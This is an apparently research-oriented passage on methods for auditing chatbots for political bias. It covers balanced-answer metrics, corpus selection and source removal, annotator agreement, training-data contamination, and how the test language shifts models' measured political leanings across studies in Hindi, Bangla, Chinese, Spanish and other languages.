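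Grok's average approval was almost equal between the two sides, but its answers were never the most neutral. On 95% of the issues, another type of answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less, so equal treatment can just mean that everyone gets an equally mediocre answer.

On average, each side's approval of the balanced answers was less than 10 points lower than its approval of an answer that took its side. But the gap reached 26 points for conservatives on abortion and 14 for liberals on police funding. Some people objected to seeing the other side's case at all, so equal space doesn't guarantee equal approval. The comparison also covered only eight types of answer, so a better one may exist.

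With more than two sides, the auditor has to decide how to measure equality. Suppose three groups approve of one answer at 75, 70 and 50%, and of another at 51, 49 and 52%. Minimising the gap between groups means choosing the second answer, although approval is more than 20 points lower in two groups and only two points higher in the third. Maximising the lowest approval means choosing the first. Stray and colleagues found that such rules gave similar results on their data, but they had only two sides per issue.

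They also suggest that some people may prefer approval to be proportional to each side's size. That seems a poor standard for the five-party parliament, because an answer would then be perfectly balanced if 68% of Party A's supporters approved of it and only 16% of Party E's did. Size is a reasonable basis for dividing space, but a small party's voters have as much reason as anyone to expect an answer they can accept.

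The method is also expensive. The study's 29,736 rated answers come to about 186 for each type of answer on each issue. Divided equally, that is 93 per side with two sides, but only about 37 with five. An auditor abroad could save money by testing fewer issues, or by having people rate only the answers on which other measures disagree.

### Very small and extremist parties

If texts are allocated by vote share, a party with 0.5% of the vote gets five out of 1,000, which is too few to show how the model treats it. Giving every registered party 200 texts isn't practical either. German courts generally allow broadcasters to leave a party out of an election programme if both its last result and its polls are below the threshold for entering parliament, usually 5%. An auditor can set a similar cut-off before testing the model.

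The cut-off for including a party should depend on votes and polls, not just seats. In the 2025 German election, the FDP and BSW each finished below 5% and won no seats, although together they received more than 4.5 million votes. Grouping the excluded parties as "others" doesn't solve the problem, because an average across an animal-rights party and a neo-Nazi party is meaningless.

Extremist parties can be large, so a size threshold won't settle whether to include them. The German rules usefully separate a party's reputation from the content of its campaign films. A broadcaster may not reject a film because it suspects the party of being unconstitutional, which only the Federal Constitutional Court can decide. But it may reject a film that obviously and seriously breaks the law, for example by inciting hatred.

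An auditor can follow the same principle by including the party, marking its most extreme texts, and reporting their results separately. Deleting these texts without saying so would make the party look milder than it is, and leaving them unmarked would make a low score hard to interpret. For example, a model may refuse to polish a speech that calls for expelling an ethnic minority. The refusal is evidence of bias against the party only if the model helps with comparable speeches from other parties.

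### When one side's outlets are less accurate

Balance is easiest to defend on questions of value. Stray and colleagues limited their study to these, asking, for example, whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. They expect that having to satisfy critics on both sides would also encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this, and people sometimes approve of false statements that suit them.

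In 2017 the BBC interviewed the former British chancellor Nigel Lawson, who incorrectly said that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade. The interviewer didn't challenge the claim, and Ofcom ruled in 2018 that the programme had broken its accuracy rules. The BBC was allowed to air a minority view as long as it corrected any factual errors.

An accurate model can look biased when one side's articles in a corpus contain more false claims than the other's. Suppose one side's 200 articles contain 20 false claims and the other side's 200 contain 60. A model that corrects 90% of the false claims from each side will correct 18 from the first and 54 from the second. An auditor who counts corrections will report that the model is three times as critical of the second side. If the model instead corrected 12 of the first side's false claims and 54 of the second's,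 the rates would be 60% and 90%, which would be good evidence of unequal treatment.

Auditors do better to include typical outlets from each side than to use only reliable ones, because a side's most reliable outlets may be its most moderate, and the corpus would then show little about how the model treats that side's other outlets. They can label the accuracy of individual claims separately from slant and compare how often the model corrects each side. They should also count how often it "corrects" true claims, because a model that challenges everything one side says will also catch all of that side's errors.

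The reliability of the labels depends on the people who check the claims. Checkers from different political camps can work independently, without seeing the outlet's name, and start with claims that official statistics or original documents can settle. If they still disagree about a claim, the auditor can mark it "disputed" and leave it out of the correction rates.

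## How are the texts chosen, labelled and checked?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot summarises Hindi articles that support India's ruling BJP as faithfully as articles that criticise it. The table lists, in order, the steps in building a corpus for that test and the error each step prevents.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim to be tested | Picking the most striking result afterwards |
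| 2. List the outlets or parties | Forgetting small and new ones |
| 3. Set one period for all of them | Mistaking a change in the news for a difference between sides |
| 4. Find events that all sides covered | Comparing one side's scandals with the other's budget reports |
| 5. Draw articles at random for each event | Choosing articles that fit the auditor's expectations |
| 6. Remove bylines, outlet names and links | Measuring the model's reaction to a name |
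| 7. Match the sides on topic, genre and length | Mistaking style for politics |
| 8. Label each article | Assuming that every article follows its outlet's line |
| 9. Have other people check the labels | Relying on one person's judgement |
| 10. Document every choice | Leaving readers unable to repeat or question the test |
| 11. Update the corpus | Using outdated labels and texts the model has memorised |

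As with the weights for each side, the auditor should settle the first ten steps before testing the model.

### From a claim to a sample

An auditor can work out which labels the articles need from a specific claim, such as "The chatbot's summaries keep fewer of the main points from articles critical of the BJP than from supportive ones." "The chatbot is biased against the opposition" is too vague to guide the choice of texts.

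Existing collections are often labelled for other purposes. For *You Are What You Read*, Trivedi, Mahor and colleagues (2026) had 14 people label 448 Hindi articles from four large outlets, with three people reading each article. The labels record whether an article contains clickbait, one-sided selection, slanted framing or omissions, but not which party benefits. An auditor could use them to test whether a model recognises slanted reporting, but would have to label the articles again to compare how the model treats the BJP and its opponents.

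The Hindi set also has a problem because its articles' dates differ by outlet. The 171 articles from *Live Hindustan* come from January to November 2024, a period that includes a general election, while the 277 from *Aaj Tak*, *Dainik Bhaskar* and *Jagran* come from late November and December 2025. The labellers found bias in 52% of the *Live Hindustan* articles and 62% of those from *Aaj Tak*, but nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to the outlets and how much to the news at the time. The dates differ because only *Live Hindustan*'s website had an index from which the researchers could sample older articles. Sampling that outlet from December 2025 as well would have solved the problem.

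*Read Between the Lines* instead starts its Bangla benchmark from 46 controversial events in Bangladesh, such as the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building, and collects one to five articles about each, 200 in all. Only 33 of the articles lean towards the government, so at least 13 events have no pro-government article. An auditor who wants both sides of every event would have to find more articles or drop those events.

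The benchmark's list of 54 sources needs cleaning too. It includes blogs, the US embassy and Jamaat-e-Islami's website, and a few outlets appear twice under different spellings. BBC Bangla alone supplies 37 articles. A party's statement can be useful, but the auditor should match it with statements from other parties, not with news reports.

Articles from a political newspaper aren't always about politics, and a football report from a right-wing newspaper can't show how a model treats the right. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, surveyed 12 collections of texts labelled by political leaning, all in English and about the United States. They used a model to detect political texts in one large news collection, and it classified only a third of the articles as political. They read examples of the rest and found that most were about something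 else.

### What shared events leave out

Comparing articles about the same events is the best way to keep topics equal, but it misses selection bias, the slant in what an outlet chooses to cover. Suppose that in one month India's pro-government outlets cover 60 political events and its critical outlets cover 70, with 40 events covered by both. A corpus of shared events omits the 20 that only pro-government outlets covered and the 30 that only critical outlets covered. A newspaper that reported a minister's resignation soberly but never mentioned the corruption inquiry that led to it would look almost neutral in such a corpus. The news aggregator Ground News calls stories covered mostly by one side "blindspots".

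Outlets also choose which parts of an event to report. *QUOTUS* (2015) compared how outlets covered and quoted the same US presidential speeches. If one newspaper quotes the passage on jobs and another the passage on immigration, both may quote accurately, and a labeller who reads only one of them will find nothing wrong. Trivedi and colleagues note that spotting an omission often requires knowledge of the event that the article doesn't provide. Wording was little help either, because on the vocabulary measure they examined most closely, articles with omissions looked like articles without them and only clickbait stood out.

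The auditor can deal with this by adding a second sample, drawn at random from all the political articles each outlet published. To find events that no outlet covered, the auditor also needs a list of events from other sources, such as court rulings, parliamentary votes and official statistics.

Story selection matters most for chatbots that search the web. An auditor could ask one for the month's main political news and count the stories it mentions. Suppose it mentions 12 of the 20 stories covered only by the government's supporters (60%) and six of the 30 covered only by its critics (20%). A test using only the 40 events both sides covered could not reveal that gap.

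### Removing clues about the source

A model may react more to a newspaper's name than to the article. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen2.5 7B, on pairs of news stories with the same content under different outlet names. The models were asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred certain outlets. In a test with real articles, accounting for these preferences substantially changed the conclusions about the models' political bias. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly failed, so an auditor has to remove the outlet's name from the text.

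Details about the speaker can have the same effect. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the researchers attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that such a person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. Its answer may therefore have reflected how well the statement fitted the speaker rather than how trustworthy the speaker was. In either case, the audit would be measuring the model's response to the speaker as well as to the text.

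Some clues to an article's outlet are easy to miss. *Multi-view Models for Political Ideology Detection of News Articles* (2018) removed links back to the outlet and standard footers, such as the *Daily Beast*'s invitation to subscribe. Even careful cleaning leaves traces of a newspaper's style. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) deleted the names of authors and outlets from 34,737 American articles, but BERT, an early language model trained for the task, still picked the right outlet out of 73 80% of the time.

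They also trained BERT to label articles left, centre or right. It was correct 80% of the time on articles from outlets in its training data, but only 37% of the time on articles from new outlets. Always giving the most common label would have been correct 42% of the time. BERT had mostly learned to recognise outlets, so an auditor who tested it only on familiar ones would have overestimated its ability to identify political leaning.

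A current chatbot may recognise a newspaper's style as well. The auditor can check this by asking it to name the outlet for a sample of cleaned articles. It is also worth running the whole test twice, with and without the outlets' names, because the difference shows how strongly the model reacts to those names. Politicians' names should stay in, since an article may make no sense without them.

### When the outlet's label is wrong for the article

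Of the seven collections of news articles in Volf and Simko's survey, five give each article its outlet's slant label. This saves work, and in American data the label is usually right. Baly and colleagues found that only 3.1% of their articles had a different label from their outlet. But AllSides supplied both labels, and it picks articles to show its readers how each side sees a story, so those articles are probably more typical of their outlets than a random sample would be.

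*Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson and colleagues, 2023) reports a stricter test, in which trained coders labelled articles without knowing the source. Their left or right label matched the outlet's for 631 of 662 articles, or 95%. That figure leaves out 104 articles they judged neutral, about one in nine of the political ones, although the researchers had set out to sample outlets labelled left or right. The errors were also uneven. The coders labelled as conservative five of the 16 articles from Media Matters for America, a left-wing group that monitors conservative media.

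An earlier study that Park and colleagues describe found mismatches in more than half of 460 articles on guns and immigration. It used non-experts as labellers and covered only two topics, so the true rate for ordinary political news is probably much lower. *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets* (Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2020) warns against assuming that an outlet leans the same way on every topic. That assumption is especially risky where economic and cultural views don't align, as in the Netherlands.

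Wrong labels usually make a real bias look smaller. Suppose a model keeps 80% of the main points from supportive articles and 60% from critical ones, and 10% of the labels on each side are wrong. The auditor will measure 78% for articles labelled supportive (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60) and 62% for those labelled critical, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the gap shrinks to 10 points.

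An outlet's reputation is a much worse guide to the accuracy of its articles than to their slant. Park and colleagues found that outlet-level and article-level labels for true and false news matched only 51% of the time. Their coders rated 64 of 76 articles from Bipartisan Report, a site classed as unreliable, as mostly true. An auditor can therefore start from outlet labels for slant and correct them by reading the articles, but has to check accuracy article by article.

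### How much should the labellers agree?

Two people who label articles at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of articles on which the two people agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

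The Bangla benchmark's two labellers agreed on 73.5% of the articles, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. The final labels are 47.5% critical of the government, 36% neutral and 16.5% government-leaning. Two people assigning labels randomly at those rates would agree on 0.475² + 0.36² + 0.165², or about 38% of the articles. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly (0.735 − 0.382) / (1 − 0.382) = 0.57, in line with the published 0.574. Researchers usually call that moderate agreement. Most of the disagreements were about whether an article was neutral.

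For the Hindi set, kappa was 0.81 on whether an article was biased. The labels were split almost evenly, so chance agreement was about 50% and the labellers must have agreed on roughly nine articles in ten. This doesn't show that the Hindi labellers were better than the Bangla ones, who had three options instead of two and had to decide which side an article favoured.

Kappa also drops when one label is very common. If two people each call 90% of articles neutral and agree on 85% of all articles, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.17. An auditor should therefore publish the raw agreement and the number of articles with each label alongside kappa.

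A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because annotators with the same training and blind spots will agree on the same mistakes. When annotators in the Bangla project disagreed, a third person chose the label, partly by looking again at the outlet's political affiliation. That is reasonable if the aim is to guess the author's intention, but it lets the outlet's affiliation influence what should be a judgement of the article.

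### Who should do the labelling?

Local experts are the obvious choice, and they are hard to replace for judging what a text leaves out. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) used them in 15 countries, including Egypt, India, Japan, Peru and Romania, for *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. One group of experts wrote or verified a short paragraph on each of 30 topics. A second group used these paragraphs as a guide to score chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. The groups were separate, so no expert scored a chatbot against their own writing.

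The study covered the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025. Grok had the highest overall average at 4.59, followed by Gemini at 4.35, and Meta AI had the lowest at 3.63. The chatbots were mostly neutral in style, with country averages from 3.75 in Argentina and Indonesia to 4.69 in the United Kingdom. They scored lower for balance, with the lowest average, 3.38, in Peru. The experts' notes are more revealing than the scores. On Romanian healthcare, for example, the chatbots described the system accurately but largely left out the hospital fires and infection scandals that dominate the Romanian debate, an omission that a labeller from abroad would probably have missed.

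The published report includes no measure of how much the experts agreed, and Dragomir and colleagues accept that another panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently. If different experts marked different countries, as seems likely, part of the gap between Britain and Argentina may come from differences in how strictly they marked, so comparisons between chatbots within one country are safer.

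Experts have political views too. Trivedi and colleagues interviewed candidates and tried to accept only those with no political leaning. An interview can exclude party loyalists, but not people who see their own political views as common sense. An earlier Hindi project, which Trivedi and colleagues summarise, instead had two native speakers with opposing politics label 1,388 articles as pro-BJP, anti-BJP or neutral, and a third settled their disagreements. The agreement between the two labellers, measured by kappa, was 0.65.

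That lower figure is not necessarily a weakness, because disagreement between labellers can show the auditor that an article is disputed, as when a BJP supporter calls it neutral and an opponent calls it supportive. It therefore seems better to recruit a panel from a country's main political camps and keep every member's label than to use people who claim to have no politics. The American data set *MBIC* (2021) also records the labellers' backgrounds, so other researchers can check whether the labels depend on those backgrounds. Finding labellers from every camp will be hard in a country with ten parties, and dangerous where supporting the opposition is a crime.

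Language models are much cheaper, but the choice of model can determine the result. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four models to rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. They chose models of different origin for specific reasons:

- Grok 4, to see whether it would be lenient towards Grok's own work.
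- Claude Opus 4.6, because Claude models had done well at rating bias and Anthropic trains them to be even-handed.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a model from outside the West.
- Mistral Medium 3.5, for a European one.

DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so an auditor who used just one of them would have reported either 13% or 75% of the articles as biased. All four models agreed exactly on just 24% of the articles, and their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.40. But every model found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, although Grok found the smallest difference. The ratings are therefore decent evidence about which encyclopedia is more biased, but poor evidence about how biased either one is.

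Vlahos and colleagues took the parties' positions from a survey of human experts, so any bias the models had about the parties could not shape the categories. They did not compare the models' ratings with human ones, and four models from three continents can still share mistakes, as the models in the Bangladeshi outlet study may have done. An auditor could have several models draft labels for a large corpus and a mixed local panel independently label a few hundred of the articles. If the two sets of labels differ more for one political side than for the other, the models' labels aren't safe to use.

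### Copyright, blocked crawlers and texts the model has seen

Copyright often limits what an auditor can publish more than what they can study. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy texts they can lawfully access, analyse them by computer and keep the copies so that others can verify the results, but not republish them. Companies and independent journalists have a weaker exception, which publishers can opt out of. Rules outside the EU vary.

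A common compromise is to publish links and labels without the text. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) did this for thousands of American articles, giving each one's link, outlet, slant label and topics. Where governments close newspapers, the articles may vanish with the website, so the auditor should keep a secure copy that other researchers can inspect. Parliamentary records are easier to share than news because they are usually free to republish.

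When publishers block automated crawlers, an automatic collection may tilt towards state outlets, as the English web crawls have. Auditors can ask the publisher for permission, use a licensed archive or copy the articles by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred articles. They should list the outlets they could not include.

Contamination means that the model saw the test material during training. *Read Between the Lines* acknowledges that its articles predate the training of the models it tested, which may have raised the scores. In a fairness audit, the main danger is uneven contamination, because a model that has read one side's articles many times may summarise them better for that reason alone. Later models may also train on the labels, since the Hindi and Bangla sets are both public.

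Auditors can avoid most memorisation by using articles published after the model's training data ends. They can also compare the results for older and newer articles. If a gap between the sides appears only in the older ones, memorisation is a likely cause, though the politics of the two periods may differ too. Similarly, Volf and Simko point out that the same article can appear in several collections. A labelling model trained on one collection and tested on another may then look better than it is.

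Good documentation shows how many texts the auditor lost at each step, and why. Vlahos and colleagues started with 9,752 members of government and matched 6,846 of them to party positions. Of these, 1,836 had suitable articles in both encyclopedias, and 1,394 remained after further checks. Readers can see from these counts that the results mostly concern politicians prominent enough to have two articles in English.

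An update should replace only part of the corpus. For example, the auditor could keep half of the articles private and unchanged, and replace the other half every six months. The fixed half would allow comparisons between model versions, and the new half would show whether memorisation is distorting those comparisons. The fixed half should keep its labels from the day of publication. Articles sent to a chatbot through a company's servers may not stay private, so the auditor should check whether the company trains on its customers' data.

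## Does the language of the test change the result?

Usually it does, though seldom enough to move a model from one side of politics to the other. Models that lean left in English mostly lean left in other languages too. But the size of the lean varies, and so can the order in which an audit ranks the models. It is harder to say why, because translating a test changes three things at once:

- **Wording:** a translator has to choose among words with different overtones, and sometimes gets one wrong.
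- **The model's skill:** most models have learned from far more English than Urdu or Zulu, and a model that only half understands a statement may answer almost at random.
- **Political context:** a question in Turkish suggests that the user is in Turkey, and most Turkish text was written for readers there.

These causes call for different responses. A bad translation is the auditor's mistake. Poor skill in the language is a fault in the model, but not a political preference. Responding to context may be what users want, if it means that a Turkish question about "the government" gets an answer about Turkey's government.

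### Pulling the three apart

An auditor can separate context from the other two by crossing language with country. Suppose the scores run from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the auditor tells the model where the user lives:

| Language | User in Britain | User in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Spanish | −0.4 | −0.2 |

An ordinary translated test compares only the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 0.3. The full table shows that 0.2 of this difference comes from the country and 0.1 from the language.

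That remaining 0.1 could come from the wording, so the auditor also needs several versions of each statement within each language. If scores for the same user range from −0.3 to −0.1 across the Spanish versions, a gap of 0.1 between one English version and one Spanish version is weak evidence that the language changed the result.

An auditor can check whether the model understands each statement by asking it which side of politics would agree. If the model can't identify the side, its own answer to the statement isn't evidence of an opinion. Random answers pull a score towards the middle, as in the parliamentary voting tests, so a model that doesn't understand the statements can appear moderate.

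In 2025, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin gave 15 models the Political Compass test in 33 languages, crossing language with assigned nationalities from the 50 most populous countries, according to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026). Changing the language spread the scores about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality. But the questionnaires were machine translations, so some of the apparent effect of language may be translation error.

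### One questionnaire in English, Spanish and French

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested how much of the language effect remains when the wording changes. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. They submitted each statement separately so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and ran the whole test four times. The table shows the economic scores, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

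| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Every model scores on the economic left in every language. On the social axis, 14 of the 15 scores are on the libertarian side, and the exception is GPT-3.5 in French. French moved GPT-3.5 far to the right but GPT-5.2 to the left, so its effect is not consistent across models.

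The ranking of the models is much less stable. The five models form ten pairs, and switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order within four or five of those pairs, depending on the axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking was almost useless for predicting the others. This is partly because the models are so similar. The three GPT models are within 0.07 points of each other on the English economic axis, and their order could change if the test were run again. But all four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which went from the least left-wing model to the most left-wing.

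The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with DeepL machine translations. Thirteen of the 30 original differences between languages had been robust, meaning they did not depend on a few particular statements. Twelve of these kept their direction and stayed robust, so the official translations can't be the main cause of the differences.

Paraphrasing made more difference. The researchers reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish then disappeared, and four models moved robustly to the left in Spanish, whereas only Mistral Large had done so before. Rewording the English test alone moved four of the models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on economics, while switching from official English to official Spanish had an average effect of only 0.8 points.

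Some of that movement may reflect changes in meaning from translation through German, and the researchers collected the reworded answers in separate sessions. Even so, an auditor who compares one English version with one Spanish version can't safely attribute a gap of a point or two to language. A second online quiz, from IDRlabs, also gave different results in different languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction.

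The effect of language can also depend on the political identity a model adopts. Qwen-2.5 showed no robust differences between languages without an assigned identity, but it did when the researchers had the models answer as supporters of Argentine political camps, such as *peronista* or *libertario*.

### Audits with many languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven open-weight models on official versions of the Political Compass in 14 languages. They gave the models each statement with 11 differently worded instructions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". This tests sensitivity to the instruction, but they did not reword the statements.

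Of the 91 possible pairs among the 14 languages, between 13 and 53 differed significantly, depending on the model and axis. Answers in English were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian, while those in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were often more centrist or right-wing.

Larger models generally had more language pairs with significant differences, which Gurgurov and colleagues take as a sign that these models hold more distinct views in each language. A simpler explanation may be that larger models give steadier answers, which makes small differences easier to detect. Aya Expanse 32B had the most significant pairs, 53 on the social axis, although its scores in nearly all languages are close together on the compass. An auditor should therefore report the size of each gap as well as whether it is significant.

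Unusable answers also varied by language. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.5 in English and 29.3 in Russian, figures that the paper calls counts in one place and percentages in another. Lack of skill in a language is probably not the only cause, because the average was almost as high in Spanish, which the model officially supports, and only 2.5 in Slovenian, which it doesn't.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) covers even more languages. It reports a DeepSeek model's average scores in 32 languages, each based on 62 statements. Negative scores indicate left-wing or libertarian answers, and positive scores indicate right-wing or authoritarian ones. The 95% confidence interval includes zero in 18 of the languages, among them Spanish, French, German, Hindi, Russian and Chinese, so the data don't show a lean in either direction for those. Of the other 14 scores, eight are negative,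 including those for English, Arabic and Persian, and six are positive. Chance alone would produce only one or two intervals that exclude zero, so some of the differences between languages are probably real.

However, those intervals are a poor way to compare two particular languages. English scores −1.10, with an interval from −2.07 to −0.04, and Spanish scores −0.03, with an interval from −0.97 to 0.86. Only the English interval excludes zero, but the two overlap heavily. A better test would match the statements across languages and calculate the difference in score for each one.

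The highest scores are in three South African languages, Zulu (2.62), Xhosa (2.02) and Tsonga (1.82). These scores aren't enough to conclude that the model becomes authoritarian in those languages. The study calculates scores from how strongly the model agrees or disagrees with each statement, and doesn't clearly explain how it handles statements where agreement is left-wing. If it doesn't reverse the scoring for those statements, a model that tends to agree with statements it doesn't understand will score as right-wing. It's also unclear how the statements, which come from Helwe's study, were translated. Nadeem and colleagues call them human-translated and culturally adapted, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe them as machine translations.

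An earlier study from the same group, *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025), looked at one country in more depth. It adapted the 62 statements to Pakistani politics and translated them into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Three native speakers of each language checked the translations. Most of the 13 models gave left-wing, libertarian answers overall, but the GPT models moved from the libertarian left in English to the authoritarian left in the Pakistani languages.

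The careful adaptation also makes that shift hard to interpret. The English test used the original statements, so the language, wording and political context all changed together. Running the adapted statements in English would have shown how much of the shift came from the adaptation. The paper also contradicts itself on Sindhi, describing the answers as consistently libertarian-left in one passage and as moving towards the authoritarian right in another.

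Whoever marks the answers may also be worse at some languages. In one example from the Pakistani study, an Urdu answer expressing a religious idea of justice is marked as support for violence. An auditor can check for this by having native speakers mark a sample of answers in each language.

### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, did make that check. Instead of using a questionnaire, they also asked models to write letters, reports and stories about political issues, which is closer to ordinary use. They grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and chose 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China. With 100 writing tasks, three ways of framing each issue and two languages, this gave 36,000 prompts per model.

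Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a five-point scale from wholly positive to wholly critical. Its ratings agreed with human labels almost equally well in both languages, scoring 0.81 out of 1 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. The table shows the percentage of texts rated mostly or wholly critical.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
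|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.4 | 17.9 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.7 | 32.6 | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 27.1 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.4 |

All four models were less critical on Chinese issues when writing in Chinese, much as models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin. On American issues, only the two Chinese models became more critical. Lim and Röttger conclude that writing in Chinese makes models more critical of the United States, but this is true of the two American models only on some issues.

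They also compared the effect of language with the effect of where a model was made. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of texts have the same mix of stances. The average was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models, so language mattered slightly more. Both effects varied widely by issue. Language mattered most on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of COVID-19, while the model's origin mattered more on US economic policy and US influence in Latin America.

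The issues are balanced in number but less so in content. Those about China come from American news and those about the United States from Chinese news, so each country appears largely as the other's press sees it. The "US" list also includes China's panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea. A positive text on either topic would favour China, if it favoured any country. An auditor could draw half of each country's issues from its own press, and report separately on issues that involve both.

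### Do opinions transfer between languages?

The main evidence against a large effect of language comes from Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They screened 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. Overall, the models' answers in each of the other languages did not differ significantly from their answers in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

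Similar answers could still be a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 to prefer either left-wing or right-wing positions, using only English-language party manifestos. The models' answers moved in the chosen direction in all five languages, with few significant differences between languages, so a political preference trained in English evidently carries over to the other four.

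This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Suppose a model scores −6 in English and −2 in Turkish, and right-wing training in English moves both scores by three points. The new opinion has transferred fully, but the gap between the languages is still four points. Transfer shows that the languages are connected inside the model, but it reveals little about whether they started with the same score.

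The choice of languages explains some of the disagreement. Weeber's five languages are all Western European and have plenty of training text, and none of Gurgurov's outliers is among them. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues found differences in Spanish and French, so the questions must matter too. Both studies tested a version of GPT-3.5. Testing it in French moved its Political Compass score almost five points to the right. On the voting advice statements, its answers differed significantly between languages only on environmental protection or the welfare state, if at all. A language's associations may affect answers to broad statements about morality and society more than answers to specific policy proposals. The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

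Lerner and Yvon summarise a 2026 study that varied language and phrasing together and found that the effect of language depended on the question. Lim and Röttger's results also suggest this. If so, averaging over many questions can hide real differences, and choosing a few sensitive questions can exaggerate them.

The two groups of studies also differ in what they count as the same result. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers 14 languages, changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Yet in every language, a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian scored closer to that corner than to the opposite one. The scores are stable enough to show roughly where a model stands, but not to rank models that are half a point apart.

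Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same models both questionnaires in Weeber's five languages plus Turkish, Persian and Polish, with several independently written versions of every statement. If the voting advice answers also diverged in Turkish and Persian, the choice of languages would be the better explanation. If they stayed similar across languages while the Political Compass answers changed, the choice of questions would be the better explanation.

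### When a translation reverses the stance

Translation errors are most damaging when they turn a statement into its opposite. In *XNLIeu* (2024), a Basque test of language understanding, machine translation turned the English sentence "No, I live off campus" into the Basque for "I don't live off campus", because the system attached the "no" to the verb. The same mistake would turn "No, Catalonia should stay in Spain" into a call for independence. Another error changed "I was still scared" to "I am still scared". A similar change of tense could make a party's abandoned policy look current. Professional translators corrected such errors when they revised the Basque text.

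A few reversals can badly distort the score on a short test. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to 16 of 20 statements and the right-wing answer to four. With left counted as −1 and right as +1, it scores (4 − 16)/20 = −0.6. If the translation reverses the meaning of three statements that had received left-wing answers, a model with unchanged views will give the opposite answer to each. An auditor using the original marking key will then count 13 left-wing answers and seven right-wing ones, for a score of −0.3, half the original.

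The DeepL results suggest that this is rare in Spanish and French, but they give little reason to expect the same in Basque or Balochi. Machine translation also works less well on some parties' texts than on others', so the errors may affect one side more than the other. A cheap safeguard is to show the translated statements to two native speakers who haven't seen the originals and ask which side would agree with each one. If their answers don't match the marking key, the auditor should correct the statement or drop it.

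Established surveys offer another way to avoid machine translation. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest World Values Survey has official questionnaires in more than 50 languages. But the official versions aren't always equivalent. Native speakers who compared them with the English version for *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) found that the Mandarin version lacked several important questions. The researchers kept the official wording because people in each country had answered that version. This is the right choice for comparing a model with a population.

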